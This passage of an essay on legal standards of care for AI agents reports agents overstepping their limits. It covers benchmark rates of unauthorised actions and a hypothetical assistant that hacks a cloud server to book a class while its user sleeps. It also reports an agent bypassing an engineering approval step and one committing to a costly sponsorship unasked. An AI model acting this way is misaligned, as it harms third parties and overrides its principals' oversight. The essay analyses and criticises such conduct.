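| Runs that overstepped | 19.2% | 43–61% for the most capable models, 3–39% for the others |

The researchers' selection of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Cao and colleagues wanted every task to include a shortcut that agents would be tempted to take. They ran each draft task four times on each of two models and revised it if agents overstepped in fewer than two of the eight runs. Because this process favours tasks where agents overstep, the researchers call their benchmark a stress test and say that it doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

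The model with the highest rate, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was also one of the two used for these trials, so the researchers had partly selected tasks that led it to overstep. But the other trial model overstepped in only 17 per cent of runs. The tasks also usually offered six separate unauthorised actions, and a run counted as drift if the agent took any of them.

AuthorizationBench's tasks come from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, so they aren't a sample of ordinary use either. Emily can't use either benchmark to estimate how often her own agent will overstep. The two benchmarks also tested different models, so comparing their rates doesn't show whether agents are getting better.

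An agent that does little has few chances to overstep, so a low rate of overstepping isn't always a good sign. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3 per cent of runs on the drift benchmark, but it completed only 27 per cent of them. The more capable models completed over 90 per cent, and they usually didn't need to overstep to complete a task. For 86 per cent of the tasks the researchers examined, at least one run succeeded without any unauthorised action.

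Some of the forbidden actions in this benchmark are "implicit red lines", risky actions that nobody has prohibited but that a reasonable professional would confirm before taking. This standard is close to the law's test, except that a language model decided where most of the lines were. A person checked 20 of the tasks, and all the instructions seemed natural, but the permitted route passed inspection in only 14. In the other six, an agent may have had more excuse for leaving that route than its score suggests.

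### The class that opened at midnight

A harder example comes from *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by a group of lawyers and others convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Alice uses an AI agent as a personal assistant. She has given it a link to a document, stored by a cloud company, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells it to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase or opening private data she hasn't already let it use.

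Alice tells the assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The cloud company's service is down for maintenance then, so the assistant can't open the document with her details. It breaks into the company's servers to get them. This prolongs the outage and accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the assistant says that the break-in was a high-impact action and that it would normally have consulted Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

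The assistant had enough information to know it should not do this. Alice had told it to ask first, and in its reasoning it had even classed the break-in as something to ask about. As IMDA notes, such reasoning is not always an accurate record of how a model decided, but the instruction alone was enough. The danger to other people was also foreseeable, because a company that stores Alice's documents is likely to store theirs too, though the assistant couldn't have known that particular strangers would lose money.

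The assistant also had better alternatives. It could have tried to wake Alice with a call, kept checking whether the service was back, or looked for a waiting list. If all of these failed, it could have told her in the morning that it had missed the class. It might have avoided the problem by opening the document earlier in the evening. As in the Houston shooting, there seem to be far fewer options if we consider only the last few moments.

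Preparing earlier would also have helped with any fee. An instruction to sign up for a class normally implies permission to pay for it, but Alice had also said to check before any purchase. A careful assistant would have noticed the conflict and asked her before she went to bed.

Alice stood to lose only a place in a class, but the break-in endangered a company's service and other people's private documents. Those people would gain nothing if she got her place. Under Scanlon's test, any of them could reasonably reject a principle that let assistants break into servers to save a booking.

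The norms all weigh against breaking into the cloud company's system. Such break-ins are illegal in most countries, people ordinarily try again later when a website is down, and the company's service agreement provided for maintenance. Alice had allowed the assistant to read the document, but that didn't entitle it to break in, just as a library card doesn't entitle its holder to climb through a window when the library is closed.

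That leaves Alice's likely wishes. The assistant was right that she wanted the class, but that doesn't mean she would accept any way of getting it. She wanted to be asked before a purchase, so she would surely want to be asked before a crime. If the assistant could treat her being asleep as permission, her instruction to ask would protect her only while she was awake.

IMDA reports a similar real incident. An AI agent had fixed a bug in a company's software, but the head of engineering, who was supposed to approve the change, was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. The fix may have been good, but the company had decided that a person should check it first.

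### When disobeying is reasonable

Agency law lets agents depart from their instructions in some emergencies. Under *When agent may disobey instructions* (Montana Code Annotated, 2013), an agent may disobey when this is "clearly for the interest" of the principal and there isn't time to communicate with them. Alice's assistant could argue that the class was filling up while she slept. But a break-in that might bring the police to her door isn't clearly in her interest, and acting in a principal's interest doesn't give an agent the right to enter someone else's property.

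An earlier Restatement, which a Rhode Island court quoted in *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria*, dealt with unforeseen situations that the principal's terms did not cover. The assistant would have trouble meeting that condition too, because although Alice may not have foreseen the outage, she had said what to do about any high-impact action.

An 1888 case from the Supreme Court of Missouri shows a sensible use of the emergency rule. A man whose wife was ill sent a messenger to fetch a Dr McCowen, who was unavailable. The messenger could either ride fourteen miles back for new instructions or find another doctor. The court held that the emergency allowed him to engage another doctor, because the purpose of the errand was to get medical help for the wife.

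Suppose instead that the cloud service is working, but the class fills up within a minute. The studio is running the same class an hour later, Alice's calendar is free then, and she can cancel without charge until noon. The assistant should book the later class and tell her when she wakes up. Although she didn't ask for that class, it serves the same purpose and she can easily undo the booking. If the later class cost $300 and the studio gave no refunds, the assistant should not book it, because Alice had asked to approve purchases and missing a class is a small loss.

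Now suppose the assistant is also connected to Alice's home. While she is on a long flight, a sensor reports water pouring through her kitchen ceiling. The assistant closes the main valve, but the water keeps coming. It messages her and gets no reply, so it pays an emergency plumber $200, although she has told it never to spend money without asking. Disobeying her is reasonable here because the damage is serious and getting worse, nobody can reach her, and she would almost certainly agree. But if closing the valve had stopped the water, the plumber could have waited until she landed.

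Neither benchmark was designed to test this kind of judgement. In AuthorizationBench, the user is always available, and the researchers decide beforehand which actions are forbidden. An agent that never departed from its instructions would let Alice's kitchen flood, but it could still get a perfect score for staying within bounds.

Sometimes it is reasonable for an agent to do less than it was told to. If the studio announces at ten to midnight that it has moved the class to another city, Alice's instruction to book still stands, but her assistant should realise that she would no longer want the place and let it go unless she says otherwise.

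None of these changes makes the break-in reasonable, and neither would Alice's consent. If she had woken up and told the assistant to go ahead, it should have refused. Under section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's rules, an agent has to obey the principal's lawful instructions, and Alice could not give her assistant permission to enter a server she had no right to enter herself.

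## Air Canada's chatbot: whose care is measured, and against what

Software has no money and cannot be punished, so calling an AI agent's break-in unreasonable does not settle who should pay for the damage. A court has to decide which person or company to hold responsible and what to compare their conduct with. A small claim about two plane tickets shows how much those choices matter.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. That was false, and the answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept claims after the trip.

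Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the full fare and applied for the discount. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated Moffatt's claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

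Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to saying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and considered the chatbot part of the airline's website. Rane adds in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that such an argument would let companies blame something that nobody can punish.

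Rivers found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", and awarded damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars. He was judging the company's care rather than the chatbot's. But his decision gives little idea of what a careful airline would have done. Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it used, and he mentions no evidence about how the airline had tested it. He mainly explained that the link was no defence because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, or to check one against the other.

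Rivers seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the lack of any explanation. The Californian judges let a jury make a similar inference about the milk spilled at Kmart. Such an inference is fair when only the company knows what checks it made. If Air Canada had produced records of careful testing, Rivers would have had to decide how much testing was enough.

### A careful clerk or a good machine

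*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) argues that AI systems should meet at least the standard we apply to people in the same situation. The article is mainly for AI researchers, but a court could apply the idea too. A careful clerk would have known the refund rule or looked it up, so the chatbot's answer falls short and Moffatt wins.

Rane describes Air Canada as bound by its chatbot's words and discusses the case alongside a 1907 decision about a promise. An employee had threatened to leave unless his company renewed his contract, and its president told him, "go ahead, you're all right". The court held the company to what a reasonable person would have understood those words to mean. But Rivers decided Moffatt's case on negligence, not contract. The difference would matter for a careful airline, which would not be negligent but would still be bound by a promise.

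Comparing the chatbot with a clerk can also hide someone else's mistake. Suppose the airline had given its clerks and its chatbot the same out-of-date manual. A careful clerk would have given the same wrong answer, so the chatbot would meet the standard, even though whoever should have updated the manual had been careless.

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott also proposes judging what the machine did and making its supplier pay if it falls short. He would first compare machines with people, but once machines become safer than people, he would judge both against a reasonable computer. This could be a demanding standard for a chatbot, which could search every fare rule before answering, unlike a clerk on the phone.

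In 2022, however, a reasonable-machine standard might have been lenient. If most airlines' chatbots got refund rules wrong, and the court judged Air Canada's against a typical one, Moffatt would have lost. The court would have had to decide whether a reasonable machine is a typical one or one as good as the industry could have supplied. Judge Hand faced a similar choice with the tugs that had no working radios, and he refused to let the industry set its own standard.

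### Checking for safeguards

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would examine how the system was built instead of judging its answer. Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard" requires developers of AI agents to provide four safeguards:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when people may rely on its advice.
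- It checks from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The company that controls the system keeps tamper-evident records of what the agent did.

One of Yao's examples is a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay this, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Under Yao's standard, the agent should have shown him the terms and waited for his approval. The developer might be liable if it had not built in that step, though Heyneman could share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to spend.

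Air Canada's chatbot only answered a question, so the rule about confirmation would not help Moffatt. The verdict would probably depend on transparency. The chatbot linked to the correct page but gave no hint that its answer might be wrong. Yao would shift blame to users who ignore a clear instruction to verify what they read, so an airline could improve its position by adding "check the fare page before you buy". Rivers asked why customers should have to check at all. His objection seems right for a refund rule that the airline wrote itself and could easily have had the chatbot quote. It would be less convincing for a lawyer who cites cases invented by ChatGPT in a court filing, because checking citations is part of a lawyer's job.

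Yao's standard is attractive because a judge can see whether a system asks for confirmation without being an expert in machine learning. But a system could have all four safeguards and still often be wrong. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to clicking through confirmations, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against real court decisions.

### Keeping ordinary negligence

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts, thinks English law does not need a special standard for AI. In July 2026, it published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on harms that nobody caused deliberately. The statement lists Abbott among the experts its drafters consulted. It does not bind courts, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could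 be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that this rule does not cover an AI tool's mistakes, because the tool is not a person. A court therefore has to look for carelessness by people and firms, for example in how they designed, tested or deployed the system.

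The Taskforce concludes that a business cannot escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information. It also thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for later harms they could not foresee (Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*). Moffatt would therefore probably win against the airline, but might have no claim against a company that supplied the underlying model.

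Professionals can be negligent for not using AI, as well as for using it carelessly, for instance by failing to check its output. The test for lawyers, quoted in Legal Cheek (2026), is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" would have used AI in the same situation. Suppose a solicitor has two days to search 40,000 documents, reads a sample by hand, and misses an email that would have won the case. She may have been negligent if careful solicitors in her field would have used a cheap, reliable program that finds such emails.

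The case is harder if few solicitors use the program yet. The Taskforce's test refers to a reasonable professional, not a typical one, so a court could still rule against her. She would have a better defence if the program was new and nobody knew how often it missed things, or if using it meant sending her client's secrets to a company she had no reason to trust.

### Where the verdicts differ

This table compares the four measures in two versions of Moffatt's case. In one, the airline never checked the chatbot's answers. In the other, it tested the chatbot thoroughly and corrected every error it found, but the chatbot still gave Moffatt the wrong answer.

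| Measure | Airline never checked | Airline tested thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| A reasonable person in the chatbot's place | Moffatt wins | Moffatt wins |
| A reasonable machine | Depends on what comparable chatbots would have answered | The same |
| The Reasonable Agent Standard | Depends mainly on whether the link was enough of a warning | The same |
| Ordinary negligence by the airline | Moffatt wins | Moffatt may lose |

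The airline's testing changes the result only under ordinary negligence. That gives the airline a good reason to test, but it also means that a customer misled by a careful airline bears the loss, as Bessie Stone did when the cricket ball hit her.

### Mistakes that people don't expect

Deciding how much testing is enough is harder when a system makes mistakes that a person would not. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people can predict one another because they share a biology and much of their experience, and that they wrongly expect AI systems that sound human to be just as predictable. Researchers found that one image classifier that seemed good at recognising wolves was detecting snow in the background. When Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, Claude stocked it with tungsten cubes. A system may also answer the same question differently on different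 occasions, so passing a test once is only weak evidence that it will pass again.

Air Canada's error was an ordinary one that a new clerk could have made. Rivers's decision also contains two familiar human slips. The itemised figures add up to a loss of $670.88 for Moffatt, but two of the totals are each off by $10, so the award was $650.88.

Rane concludes that ordinary users should not have to foresee an AI system's behaviour. Its creators can foresee it better because they can test the system, but they have little incentive to look for faults or publish what they find. If a company could avoid liability by saying it had not known of a fault, it would be safer not to look. Negligence law can remove that advantage by judging the company by what it should have found out, as it does with the doctor who never opened the patient's file.

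But even a diligent company will not find every fault. In the earlier article, Rane discusses a 1949 case in which a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol near a lit heater. A rat ran out of the machine with petrol on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back to the machine, which exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the rat, but the court held the company liable because an explosion was a foreseeable kind of accident. Rane argues that erratic behaviour by AI systems is likewise foreseeable, even when the particular error is not.

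This goes too far if it means that every error was foreseeable because systems make errors, since people make errors too. Yao also points out that foreseeability this general cannot tell a court how to divide the blame between a developer and a user. It is more useful to ask how often a careful company should have expected a particular kind of error, and what preventing it would have cost.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year and gets one in a thousand wrong, costing the customer $650 each time. The airline can learn from testing that it will mislead about 100 customers, at a total cost to them of $65,000, but not which ones. If a $20,000 system for looking up fare rules would prevent 90 of these errors and save customers $58,500, the airline is negligent under the Hand formula if it doesn't install one. If preventing another five errors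 would cost $15,000 and save customers only $3,250, the airline can reasonably leave them. After installing the lookup system, it would owe nothing to the ten customers it still misleads.

### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took reasonable care. The legal scholar David Vladeck, whose argument Yao summarises, thinks this may be the only stable way to handle harm from advanced AI systems. The injured person would not have to prove how the company designed or tested its system, information the company usually controls.

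In the example, strict liability would make the airline pay $6,500 to the remaining ten customers. The airline would still install the lookup system, because that costs less than the damages it avoids, and would still skip the $15,000 precaution. The number of errors would stay the same, but the customers would no longer bear the cost. This seems fairer if the airline saves money by using a chatbot instead of clerks and the customers had no say in that decision.

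Abbott objects that strict liability can discourage companies from replacing people with safer machines. Suppose clerks would give 150 wrong answers a year, 100 of them through carelessness, while a chatbot that costs the same to run would give 120. If the airline pays for every chatbot error but only for careless errors by clerks, it pays for 100 errors with clerks and 120 with the chatbot, so it will keep the clerks and mislead 30 more customers a year. Making the airline pay for all its clerks' errors too would solve this problem but be a much bigger change in the law.

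Strict liability also doesn't entirely remove the question of what is reasonable. Rane explains that in American product liability cases, courts may judge a design defective by asking if the maker could have used a reasonable alternative. If a chatbot offered someone free flights for life, a court would probably still ask whether that person could reasonably have believed it. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 already imposes liability without fault, but for physical harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts*. The Act would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money.

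### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, US Senators Hawley and Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill about AI agents that hack into computers. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Hawley has argued that "if you break it, you pay for it" should apply to AI companies, which sounds like strict liability.

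Liability under the bill depends on fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to provide "reasonable safeguards". A court would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable. Yao's list might help, but the court could not use it to determine how strong each safeguard had to be.

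People and companies that run agents would be liable if they knowingly ran one that "recklessly causes" hacking damage. This wording, from MeriTalk's summary, seems to make the agent the reckless party. But recklessness normally requires awareness of the risk, and it is unclear how anyone could prove that software was aware of a risk. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley instead describes companies that design agents recklessly and users who deploy them recklessly. On that reading, if Alice's assistant broke into the cloud company's servers to book her class, the court would ask what Alice and the developer knew about the danger.

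The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) discussed what would happen "if it passes". The law firm also reported that a large AI provider had changed its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under terms like those, Air Canada might have been unable to recover its loss from the provider, but it would still have had to pay Moffatt.
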